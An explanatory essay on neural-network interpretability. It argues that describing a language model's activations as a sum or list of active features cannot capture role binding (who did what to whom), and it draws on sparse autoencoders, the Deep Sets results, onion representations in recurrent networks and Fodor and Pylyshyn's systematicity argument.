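# Why sums of active features cannot say who did what to whom

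## What does it mean to describe a model's state as a sum of features?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations with settings learned in training. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what information such a network holds at each step and how the network uses it. Much of the field describes the model's internal state at any moment as a sum in which each term stands for a recognisable property of the text, such as mentioning a dog or being in French. An analyst who can identify the terms can then describe the state by listing them. This approach has been productive, but it has a gap that people noticed decades before language models existed. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same dog, man and biting, so adding up those features gives the same total for both sentences.

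### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the vector at every token. Part of the update depends on that vector alone, and the rest comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains attention through three further vectors that the layer computes at each token: a query (roughly, the information needed, such as a verb's direct object), a key (the kind of information the token can provide) and a value (the information itself). The better a query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes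 to the update. The model learns its queries during training, rather than having engineers specify them.

The vector at one token after one layer is the model's activation, or state, at that point. In current models it usually has thousands of entries. Because of attention, it generally reflects other tokens too. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "dog" in "The dog bites the man." can therefore reflect only "The dog", while the activation at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, chose the full stop for this reason when they studied how three language models encode short sentences.

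A vector with n entries is also a point in an n-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this geometric view to introduce features. In its account, training leads a network to separate its inputs along certain directions in the space, each corresponding to something the network has learned to distinguish.

### Features as directions

"Feature" has no single agreed definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, give a clean one: a feature is a function that assigns a number to every text, for example 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it isn't. So defined, a feature exists whether or not any model encodes it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models do encode features, and in a particular way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024),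 in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is the activation, each vᵢ is the direction of one feature (a vector of length 1), and the coefficient aᵢ is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present. Most coefficients are zero for any given token.

A three-dimensional example shows how to recover a feature's strength from an activation. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), for "man" (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and for "bite" (0, 0, 1). With strengths 2, 1 and 3, the activation is (0.4, 2.2, 3). The strength of "dog" is the inner product of the activation with the dog direction, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2, the original strength. The same operation with the man direction gives 1. This works because the three directions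 are at right angles, so each inner product picks up one feature and cancels the others. The entries of the activation are different from the features, since 0.4 and 2.2 each mix dog with man and mean nothing alone.

In a real model, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Researchers can look for one by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a known fact, such as whether the text has a positive tone. A linear probe takes the inner product of the activations with a vector, usually adding a constant. That vector need not be the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each probe still predicts its feature perfectly because its vector is at right angles to the other feature's direction.

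A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) criticizes the literature for often conflating the two claims. Showing that the model uses the information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers edit the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the best-known case, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted toward the topic of the bridge.

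The hypothesis has quickly become popular. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using its name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Its strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, is false. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has a great deal of support but is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not among the "some". Results also depend on which feature researchers probe for. When they probed a small network trained on the board game Othello for black and white pieces, accuracy was only 62–75%, but probing for "my piece" and "your piece" raised it to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can only be tested for a named model, layer, feature and set of inputs. That seems right, and it matters for relations too. Researchers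 who fail to find "dog" and "man" in their proper places may have probed for the wrong description of those places.

### More features than dimensions

The toy case had three features in three dimensions, but a language model plausibly needs far more features than its activations have entries. The proposal that it stores them anyway, along directions that overlap, is called superposition. Overlap makes features harder to read. Suppose the toy case had a fourth feature, "written in French", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with the activation above is 3.72, although there is no French in the sentence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this cross-talk. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the errors are small and, if few features are active at once,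 unlikely to add up to much. Garg and colleagues proved that when at most k of m features are active, a width on the order of k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all of them to a fixed accuracy. Because of the logarithm, squaring the total number of features only doubles the width that suffices. But when too many features are active at once, even good arrangements fail. Shi and colleagues show this with three directions spaced evenly around a plane. A readout that sets negative values to zero can read any one feature perfectly when it is active alone, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which is also the activation when none are active.

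Researchers disagree about whether networks use superposition everywhere. The idea became popular as an explanation for why some neurons, the units inside a layer, respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network that supplied much of the classic evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running activation that layers pass along, but not in the neurons. The outcome will affect which directions an analyst should use more than it affects the form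 of the description, because a weighted sum of neurons' output directions is still a weighted sum.

### What the analyst receives

A probe needs a named feature to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for finding directions without one. An SAE is a small second network that takes the activation x, computes a long list of non-negative numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and tries to rebuild x from that list. In symbols, from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*:

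f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b come from training, σ is a function that sets low values to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, so apart from the offset, the second equation is the linear representation hypothesis again, with f as the coefficients. Training penalises both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the amount of activity in f, so the rebuilt activation is close to the original but not identical, and it is built from few directions.

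For a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions and aimed for 80 or 160 active ones per token. Shi and colleagues cite much larger dictionaries from other groups, with 16 million directions for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only roughly 12 million of the 34 million ever became active. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the size of the dictionary, so these numbers are not counts of the model's features. Careful authors therefore call an SAE's learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself encodes. A latent may match a feature, but researchers have to show that separately.

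Latents come without names. To label one, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is most active and writes a short description. Published examples include words beginning with "w", security vulnerabilities in code, and "prepositions in scientific/statistical contexts". Such labels can miss important things. Neurons are labelled in much the same way, and Shone and Dunlap describe one whose automatic description doesn't mention John, even though the neuron pushes a model toward the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

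What the analyst finally has in hand for one token is a table. Here are a few rows of an invented one, for the full stop in "The dog bites the man.":

| Latent | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 20417 | dogs and dog breeds | 7.2 |
| 3088 | biting and stinging | 5.9 |
| 51760 | adult men | 4.8 |
| 914 | end of a short statement | 3.1 |

A real table would have eighty rows or more. Anyone can produce one, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offers SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with an online demonstration. A description that gives only the active features and their strengths is a feature list. The four rows above would fit "The man bites the dog." just as well. We would have to test whether a real SAE returns the same rows for both sentences, since the activations at the two full stops may well differ and some latent may pick up the difference.

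### Roles, fillers and the binding problem

The invented table leaves out who did the biting. Linguists call a participant's part in an event its thematic role. The one who acts is the agent, and the one acted on is the patient. A participant's grammatical position can change without changing its thematic role. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject, but the dog is still the agent. More generally, a role is a position in any structure, and a filler is whatever occupies it. Zhang and McCoy use number sequences as their simplest case. The sequence 2, 1, 7 has the fillers 2, 1 and 7 in the roles first, second and third. A set of concepts that contains only the three numbers is the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. Binding means recording which filler goes with which role.

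Properties also need to be bound to objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the standard example. If a network has units for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple and a green pear activate all four, and so do a green apple and a red pear. The active units therefore don't indicate which color belongs to which fruit. The older literature calls this the "superposition catastrophe", a confusing name here because the problem is different from the crowding of directions described above. Adding dimensions reduces cross-talk but doesn't solve this problem, because the four units were already perfectly readable.

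The binding problem got its name in neuroscience. It isn't clear how the brain combines colour with shape, picks one voice out of a crowd, or matches what it sees with what it hears. Brains evidently manage it, so neuroscientists need to explain how, but an artificial network may fail to do it. Greff and colleagues trace the first statement of a simple version for artificial networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and the later debate in neuroscience to Peter Milner in 1974 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981.

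The problem came back in the 1980s with connectionism, which modelled the mind as networks of simple units. In such networks a thought is a pattern of activity spread over many units, and such a pattern, as Russin and colleagues put it, has no natural notion of parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a critique on this in 1988, with "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as the stock example. Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a way to bind fillers to roles by multiplying vectors. The debate then died down while the networks improved. In 2020 Greff and colleagues still attributed neural networks' failure to generalise as people do to the binding problem. Four years later Russin and colleagues reviewed the newer evidence and judged that modern networks had plausibly overcome one part of the 1988 critique, the claim that they could not behave compositionally, that is, recombine familiar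 parts in new ways.

If a model handles "man bites dog" correctly, the information about who bit whom must be somewhere in its activations. The question is what form that information takes and whether a list of features would contain it. Wattenberg and Viégas raised this question with interpretability researchers in a July 2024 workshop paper, just as SAEs were having their first large successes. They called the sum-of-features picture a "bag of features" and pointed out that most computer programs use data structures far more complex than bags. In their example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same total whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck.

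Wattenberg and Viégas described their arguments as conjectural and asked for experiments. They did not claim to have found a real model that loses this information. They collected ways in which networks might keep it, and warned that some of these would mislead a search for features, either by producing several directions for one concept or by making the search miss relations entirely. The duck and capybara example needs no experiment because it relies only on the rule that x + y equals y + x, but how much follows from that rule depends on what x and y can stand for.

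## What exactly does the order argument prove?

Turning the rule x + y = y + x into a theorem about meaning takes four assumptions.

1. The items that make up a state are entities and actions, such as "dog" and "bite", with no role built in.
2. Each item has one vector, which stays the same in every context.
3. The state is the sum of these vectors, and an item's weight in the sum doesn't depend on its role.
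4. Anyone reading the state has that one sum and nothing else.

Under these assumptions, swapping the participants leaves the state unchanged, because it changes only the order of the terms in the sum. No decoder can therefore tell the two sentences apart. A decoder here is any procedure that takes the state and answers a question about the text, from a linear probe to another large network. Given the same state, it will give the same answer for both sentences, or the same odds of each answer if it involves chance.

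Take vectors with two entries: dog (2, 0), bites (0, 1) and man (1, 3).

dog bites man: (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)

man bites dog: (1, 3) + (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 4)

A decoder for the question "Who did the biting?" can give only one answer at the point (3, 4), so it is wrong for one of the two sentences. More dimensions wouldn't help, because the two totals would still be equal in every entry.

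A decoder may still do well by guessing. If the dog does the biting in 95% of the sentences that contain these three words, a decoder that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time. That accuracy comes from the choice of sentences, not the state, so a fair test needs both versions of each sentence.

Order also matters outside language. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "If P, then Q" from "If Q, then P", although each pair has the same parts. A sum is still a sensible way to record that both animals are in the scene in Wattenberg and Viégas's duck and capybara example, because it is similar to both animals' vectors.

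The problem also occurs without a sequence. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same four vectors, and so the same sum, as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The sum loses the pairing of colours with shapes only because there are two objects. If the picture showed a single red square, "red" and "square" would be enough to describe it.

The damage comes from losing the assignment of fillers to roles, or of properties to objects, and "order" is a loose name for that loss. A passive sentence reverses the order of the participants without changing who bit whom. Order and assignment are easy to confuse because English often uses word order to express the assignment.

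### What does the sum keep?

The theorem would be less interesting if sums lost all sorts of other things too. They needn't. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, wanted networks for inputs that have no natural order, such as the cloud of points that a scanner records from an object. They proved that, for sets of items from a countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a function ignores order if and only if it has the form

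f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) )

Here φ turns each item x of the set X into a number or vector, and ρ is any function of the total. Half of this result repeats the theorem about dogs and men, that nothing computed from a sum depends on the order of the items. The new half is the converse, that any question whose answer doesn't depend on order can be answered from a sum, given suitable vectors.

The proof gives item number c the value 4⁻ᶜ. If "dog" is item 1, "bites" item 2 and "man" item 3, their values are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the total is 21/64. In base 4 that is 0.111, with a 1 in the place of each item present. Without "bites" the total is 17/64, or 0.101. Every set has its own total, so ρ can map each total to the right answer.

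Repeated items can give different collections the same total. For example, four copies of "bites" add up to 1/4, which is also the value of one dog. Using a base larger than the maximum number of items prevents this. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows more generally that if the items are countable and the collections are limited in size, some choice of vectors gives every collection a different total, even when items repeat. No choice of vectors does this for averages, because one dog and one man have the same average as two dogs and two men.

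"Suitable" matters because an arbitrary set of vectors can give different collections the same sum, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes for sums that skip the encoding step. With the toy vectors above, two men give (2, 6), and so do one dog and six bites. For collections of up to six items, though, every total is unique, so in a three-word sentence (3, 4) can only come from one dog, one man and one bite.

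A code that packs everything into one number is also impractical. In the base-4 code, the twentieth item contributes only about one part in a trillion, so even tiny amounts of noise would hide it. For items that vary continuously, *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result about sums of a smooth neural network's outputs. Even when every collection has a different total, some collections have totals that are far closer together than the collections themselves. A language model can use a better code because its activations have thousands of entries. If the items have directions that are nearly at right angles and few are present at once, an inner product with an item's direction gives roughly the number of times that item occurs.

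With good vectors, a sum determines which items are present and how many times each occurs, and loses only their arrangement. There are n! ways to arrange n distinct items, so the sum loses log₂(n!) bits if all arrangements are equally likely. That is 1 bit for two items, 2.6 bits for three and about 22 bits for ten. Six colours can be paired one-to-one with six shapes in 720 ways, so losing the pairing loses 9.5 bits.

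These figures are upper limits. Grammar rules out all but two orders of "dog", "bites" and "man", so specifying who bit whom takes at most one bit. If dogs do the biting 95% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.3 bits. Picking out one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits. A description can therefore capture nearly all the information in a sentence, measured in bits, and still leave out who was bitten.

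### How can a state escape the theorem?

Each of the four assumptions can fail, and a network that gets "man bites dog" right must break at least one of them.

Start with the weights. If the agent's vector counts double, "dog bites man" becomes 2(2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 4), and "man bites dog" becomes (4, 7). The vectors are the same as before and only the coefficients have changed. In principle this goes a very long way. Zaheer and colleagues compare their formula with an older one, the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation. It covers every continuous function of a fixed number of inputs between 0 and 1, whether or not order matters, and looks almost the same:

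f(x₁, …, x_M) = ρ( Σ λₘ φ(xₘ) )

The only addition is λₘ, a weight that depends on the position.

At least one kind of trained network uses weights like this. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. GRUs read one token at a time and keep a single running state, so the whole sequence had to fit into one vector. The smallest networks, whose states had 48 or 64 entries, gave a token the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by size, with earlier tokens larger than later ones. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the largest token, takes that output back in as its next input, removes it from the state and repeats this with the next largest.

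The paper calls these "onion representations". For example, if the sizes for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence "dog, man, dog" is 1.01 times the dog vector plus 0.1 times the man vector. This sum encodes the full order, but a reader would be unlikely to guess it from a table that listed dog at 1.01 and man at 0.1.

To check that the small networks relied on this code, Csordás and colleagues edited the state. They subtracted one token's vector and added another's, both scaled for the position they wanted to change. The network with 64 entries then produced the altered sequence 87% of the time. Without the learned decay in scale, the same edit worked only 21% of the time, and edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked. In networks with 512 and 1,024 entries, the separate-subspace edits worked 91% and 100% of the time.

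The limited number of dimensions is a plausible reason for the difference. By the paper's count, thirty tokens in nine positions need roughly 300 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. The experiments covered only GRUs, so it is unknown whether transformers ever use this code. It is also much better suited to reading a list from start to finish than to looking up the fifth item, so it seems an unlikely way for a language model to keep track of agents and patients in general.

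Suppose instead that the weights stay equal but a word's vector changes with its context. Only some changes make the totals differ. For example, suppose the network marks the patient by adding 1 to the second entry of its vector. "Dog bites man" is then (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 4) = (3, 5), and "man bites dog" is (1, 3) + (0, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 5). The totals are still equal because the marker adds the same amount whichever word is the patient, so the sum can show that there is a patient but not which word it is.

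If the network now swaps the two entries of the patient's vector, the sentences become (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2) and (1, 3) + (0, 1) + (0, 2) = (1, 6). The sums differ because the swap changes "dog" and "man" differently. Codes that multiply a filler's vector by a representation of its role use the same principle.

In a transformer, attention lets context change a token's vector, but attention alone doesn't solve the problem of order. Amir and colleagues list it among the operations people use to build networks that ignore order. A single attention step with no information about position treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection and adds up what they contribute. The model has to get the order from elsewhere, usually from a separate component that supplies each token's position.

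Another possibility is to build the role into the item. If "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are separate features, swapping the participants changes which items are in the sum, and the theorem no longer applies. McCoy and colleagues raise the worry that this needs a separate feature for every word in every position.

The remaining assumption, that a reader has only one vector, fits a GRU much better than a transformer. After reading "The dog bites the man.", a transformer has an activation for each token, and its later layers can use any of them. The model doesn't have to add the activations at "dog" and "man", so a relation can be encoded in how two activations compare, even if it can't be read from either one alone.

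Wattenberg and Viégas describe several forms this could take. One is a pointer, where the activation at one token includes the position of another, for example as tᵢ + A pⱼ. Here tᵢ is the content at token i, pⱼ is a vector for position j, and the matrix A depends on the relation. For example, the activation at "bites" could point to the position of its agent. Another form is a shared identifier, as in a database. A matrix A_id extracts a tag from each activation, and two tokens belong together when A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ. Distances between transformed activations can also encode grammatical structure. In BERT, an older language model, researchers found a matrix M for which the squared distance between M tᵢ and M tⱼ roughly matches the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's parse tree.

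Identifiers solve the problem of the red square and the blue circle. Let k₁ and k₂ be two identifiers, and let the activations at the four words be red + k₁, square + k₁, blue + k₂ and circle + k₂. Comparing identifiers shows that red goes with square. For a red circle and a blue square, the activations are red + k₁, circle + k₁, blue + k₂ and square + k₂, and the same comparison shows that red goes with circle.

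But suppose an analyst adds up the activations over the whole text, or merges the features found at each token into one list. Both pictures then give red, square, blue, circle, two copies of k₁ and two of k₂. This reintroduces the assumption that didn't hold for the network itself, so the analyst can no longer tell the two pictures apart. The mistake is easy to make because pooling over tokens is a natural way to summarise a long text.

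When a fact is spread over several tokens, no single vector has to contain the whole fact. A language model predicts the next token from the activation at the last one, but that activation needs only the information for that prediction. If the text continues with "The one who got hurt was the", attention only has to bring "man" to the last token.

### Which claim does the theorem refute?

People use the sum-of-features picture to describe how a network stores information, to state the linear representation hypothesis, and to justify describing a state by a list. The theorem affects these three uses very differently.

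The order argument proves only that a network can't distinguish role-reversed sentences if its code meets all four assumptions. If a network does distinguish them, its code fails at least one of those assumptions. Wattenberg and Viégas attribute to Fodor and Pylyshyn the view that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations. The theorem doesn't support that view by itself, because nothing forces a network to use fixed vectors with equal weights. The GRUs are a simple counterexample to any such general limit on order. From a single vector, they exactly repeated between 95% and 100% of unseen sequences in a task where order was half of what they had to store.

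The linear representation hypothesis also survives. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

f(x) = A z(x)

This is the same weighted sum as before, with the directions in A and the strengths in z(x). The notation shows that each strength depends on x, the whole input text. The order argument therefore proves only the almost trivial claim that two sentences have the same state if every feature has the same strength for both. A difference in the strength of one feature, such as "the agent is human", is enough to make the states differ, unless other differences cancel it.

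The hypothesis does not exclude such a feature. Lee and colleagues define a feature broadly enough to include any relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate, and Wattenberg and Viégas themselves give "red area on green background" as an example. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), takes linearity to mean that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. Neither condition limits what a feature can represent.

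Olah's second condition excludes one of the escapes, the onion code, because there a smaller dog vector means that the dog came later, not that the text is less about dogs. Csordás and colleagues therefore present their result as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that networks represent everything linearly. Neither role-specific features nor facts spread over tokens require an exception to that hypothesis.

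However, if any function of the text can be a feature, a defender of the hypothesis can always answer the order argument by adding features for the missing relation. That preserves linearity, but it doesn't explain how a network would learn so many features, or why "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" should be related. These are real objections to some linear accounts of relations, but supporting them takes evidence that the rule x + y = y + x can't provide.

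The theorem does refute the claim that a list of entities and actions completely describes a state that keeps track of roles. One pair of sentences is enough to show this, whatever code the network uses. A complete description must differ whenever the state records a difference between two sentences, but a list that contains only "dog", "man" and "bite" is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", even if the state separates them perfectly. Adding the rows "an agent is present" and "a patient is present" doesn't help because, like the constant marker, they are the same for both sentences.

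Few researchers would now explicitly defend the opposite view, that networks work entirely through directions with specific functions. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued against this view, which was influential but seldom spelled out. In a later review of the essay, Smith judged that the view had become much less common and that SAEs were more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables. People may still read an SAE's output as an inventory after they have given up the theory, though, and the order argument is a good reason to distrust that reading.

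The order argument is no reason to assume that every SAE's list omits roles. An SAE learns its directions from activations, so they need not match individual words, and some may respond to "dog" only when the dog is the agent. An analyst who gets the same list for both sentences can begin by subtracting one activation from the other. If the difference is zero, the activation at that token doesn't contain the distinction, although activations at other tokens may. If it isn't zero, the list has left something out, which could be in the SAE's reconstruction error, in latents too weak to be listed, or in activation strengths that the analyst ignored. The lists may also match only because two different latents are both labeled "dogs and dog breeds".

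## Can a separate feature for each role repair the sum?

The most direct escape from the order argument is to build the role into the item, with one direction for every noun in each role. "Dog bites man" becomes

dog-as-agent + bites + man-as-patient

which has only "bites" in common with the sum for "man bites dog".

This requires relatively few features. A model that represents 10,000 nouns in two roles needs 20,000 of them. They would take up under a third of the 65,000-direction dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for a small model, and almost none of the 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet. Ten roles would need 100,000. The activation also needs little extra width. By the k² log m formula of Garg and colleagues, doubling the number of features from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the sufficient width by less than 8%.

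Geoffrey Hinton and other connectionists suggested something like this idea in the 1980s, long before SAEs. Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) as a way for a network to represent the belief that John loves Mary. The network would activate the units {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, each with its role built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the proposal failed, and one of their reasons applies directly to sums of features.

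### Two events in one vector

Suppose a single vector has to record that a dog bites a man and a cat bites a bird. With role-specific features, the sum is

dog-as-agent + man-as-patient + cat-as-agent + bird-as-patient + 2 × bites

The sum is the same whether the dog bites the man and the cat bites the bird, or the dog bites the bird and the cat bites the man. It shows who did the biting and who got bitten, but not who bit whom. The order argument applies again, this time to fillers with their roles attached. Adding them loses the information about which ones belong to the same event.

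Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this problem with the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, for which the active features are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. They point out that the same features also fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". The feature "Mary-patient" does not specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

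They were writing about sets of active units, and a sum keeps slightly more information than a set because it counts repeats. One of their examples is the belief that John hates both Mary and Sally while Bill loves Mary. As a set, this belief has the same six features, but a sum would count Mary-patient twice and give a different total. The other confusions remain, because two agents, two verbs and two patients can combine into two events in four ways, all with the same sum. For n events with no repeated participants or verbs, there are (n!)² ways, which is 36 for three events and 14,400 for five.

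A transformer could avoid the ambiguity by recording each bite at a different token, though an analyst who pooled the features across tokens would reintroduce it. But some activations plausibly do have to represent several events at once, such as the activation the model uses to continue a summary of a fight.

### What do further repairs cost?

One could make role-specific features even more specific. The table shows how many features this would require for a vocabulary of 10,000 nouns and 5,000 verbs, assuming that every event has one agent, one verb and one patient.

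| What each feature stands for | Number of features | Smallest case that the sum confuses |
|---|---|---|
| a noun or a verb | 15,000 | one event with its roles reversed |
| a noun in a role, or a verb | 25,000 | two events |
| the same, with an event number from 1 to 10 | 250,000 | more than ten events |
| a noun in a role of one verb, such as "dog as biter" | 100 million | two events with the same verb |
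| any two parts of one event | 200 million | four events |
| a whole event | 500 billion | two events joined by "because" |

Features that combine a participant with a role, such as "dog as biter", would work for the example with John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because "Mary as loved" and "Mary as hated" are different features. They don't help in the example with the dog and the cat, since both animals bite.

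Adding features for pairs of participants, such as "dog acts on man", fixes that too. With a feature for every pair of parts, the sum is unambiguous for up to three events, but it can be ambiguous for four. Suppose that in one story the dog bites the man and chases the bird, while the cat bites the bird and chases the man. In another, the dog bites the bird and chases the man, while the cat bites the man and chases the bird. Both stories contain the same pairs of parts, each exactly once, so their sums are equal.

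Fodor and Pylyshyn skip these intermediate steps and go almost directly to features such as "agent of a loving of Mary". A feature that specifies the agent, the verb and the patient amounts to a feature for the whole event, and there are 10,000 × 5,000 × 10,000 = 5 × 10¹¹ such features, roughly 15,000 times the size of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. They note that even this isn't enough, because a list of whole events can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". One feature for each "because" sentence would take another 2.5 × 10²³ features, and since those sentences can be parts of longer ones, no finite number covers every level of nesting. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the result a "grotesque explosion of primitives" and compare it with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word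 sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Lack of room in the activation isn't what makes this explosion a problem. Increasing the number of features from 25,000 to 500 billion multiplies the logarithm in the width formula by only about 2.7, while two events now activate two features instead of six, which reduces k² from 36 to 4. If nothing else is active, the formula therefore gives a smaller width for the larger dictionary.

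The difficulty is that if the features are independent, a network has to learn to detect and use each one separately. Most of the 500 billion events never occur in any text. A reader understands "The beekeeper photographed the walrus" the first time they see it, but a model that needed a dedicated feature for that event would have had no chance to learn one.

Numbering the events avoids the explosion in the number of features. With features such as "dog as agent of event 1" and "man as patient of event 1", ten events need only 250,000 features. Ninety more, such as "event 1 happened because of event 2", would handle "because". The scheme can't represent an eleventh event, but no scheme can fit unlimited nesting into a vector of fixed size and limited precision. This repair therefore weakens the objection that role-specific features are too numerous.

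If each role feature also has an event number, the same two bites have two codes, because either bite can count as event 1. Ten events have over 3.6 million codes. The model would also need ten features for "dog as agent", one for each event number. If these features are separate, what the model learns about dogs that bite in event 1 does not carry over to dogs that bite in event 2.

### The argument from systematicity

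Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about role-specific features in general, and it is central to their paper. They contrast two views of the mind. On the view they call Classical, mental representations, like sentences, have parts that are themselves representations, and mental processes respond to how those parts fit together. On the Connectionist view, as they describe it, representations are nodes in a network, and the only basic relation between nodes is that one can activate another.

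To illustrate, they compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape and applies a rule that copies out the first part of any expression of that form. The Connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A". It reaches the same conclusion, but the first node doesn't contain the second. The structure is only in the labels, which people read but the machine doesn't use, so changing them wouldn't change its behaviour.

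The same caution applies to a latent labelled "dog as agent". Its label shares the word "dog" with "dog as patient", but that doesn't mean the network relates the two latents. This is true even though a feature is a direction spread over thousands of entries instead of a single unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a node to be a pattern over many units, and argue that a representation can be physically spread out and still have no meaningful parts.

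Fodor and Pylyshyn say that treating subsets of the active features as the sentence's parts can't supply the missing structure, because a set has too many subsets. In {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, the subset {loves, Mary-object} matches the phrase "loves Mary". But {John-subject, Mary-object} is also a subset, and "John … Mary" isn't a phrase. The set alone doesn't determine which subsets are phrases.

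Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that some abilities come together. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say one and not the other, because they could learn any page without the others. They call this connection between abilities systematicity, and they expect it in animals too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

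Shared parts explain why a system that can represent one sentence can also represent the other, since it has the parts and the rule for combining them. Independent features don't explain this. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the point to role-marked features. If "John-agent" is a basic feature, it is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", so a system could have "John-agent" without "John-patient". A designer could always install both, but then something other than the features would explain why they occur together.

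They chose the argument from systematicity partly because it assumes less than the argument from the explosion. It concerns only short sentences that everyone understands, whereas the explosion matters most if people can in principle understand unlimited numbers of sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland refused to grant that, and pointed out how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

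### Does the argument hold?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument holds for the case that matters here, although they wanted it to establish much more. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) defends it for networks in which every representation is a single node, but rejects it for networks in general, which include those that use patterns of activity. He notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's attempt to extend it is one sentence in a footnote. Russin and colleagues describe two further objections. Robert Hadley observed that a Classical system could be programmed to have gaps too, so it is too strong to require that an architecture make them impossible. David Chalmers pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a Classical system, yet their argument relies on properties that such a network would share. If the argument worked against all networks, it would also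 work against that one.

Neither these objections nor Smolensky's method of multiplying vectors supports using independent role-specific features. At most, they show that a network need not use such features.

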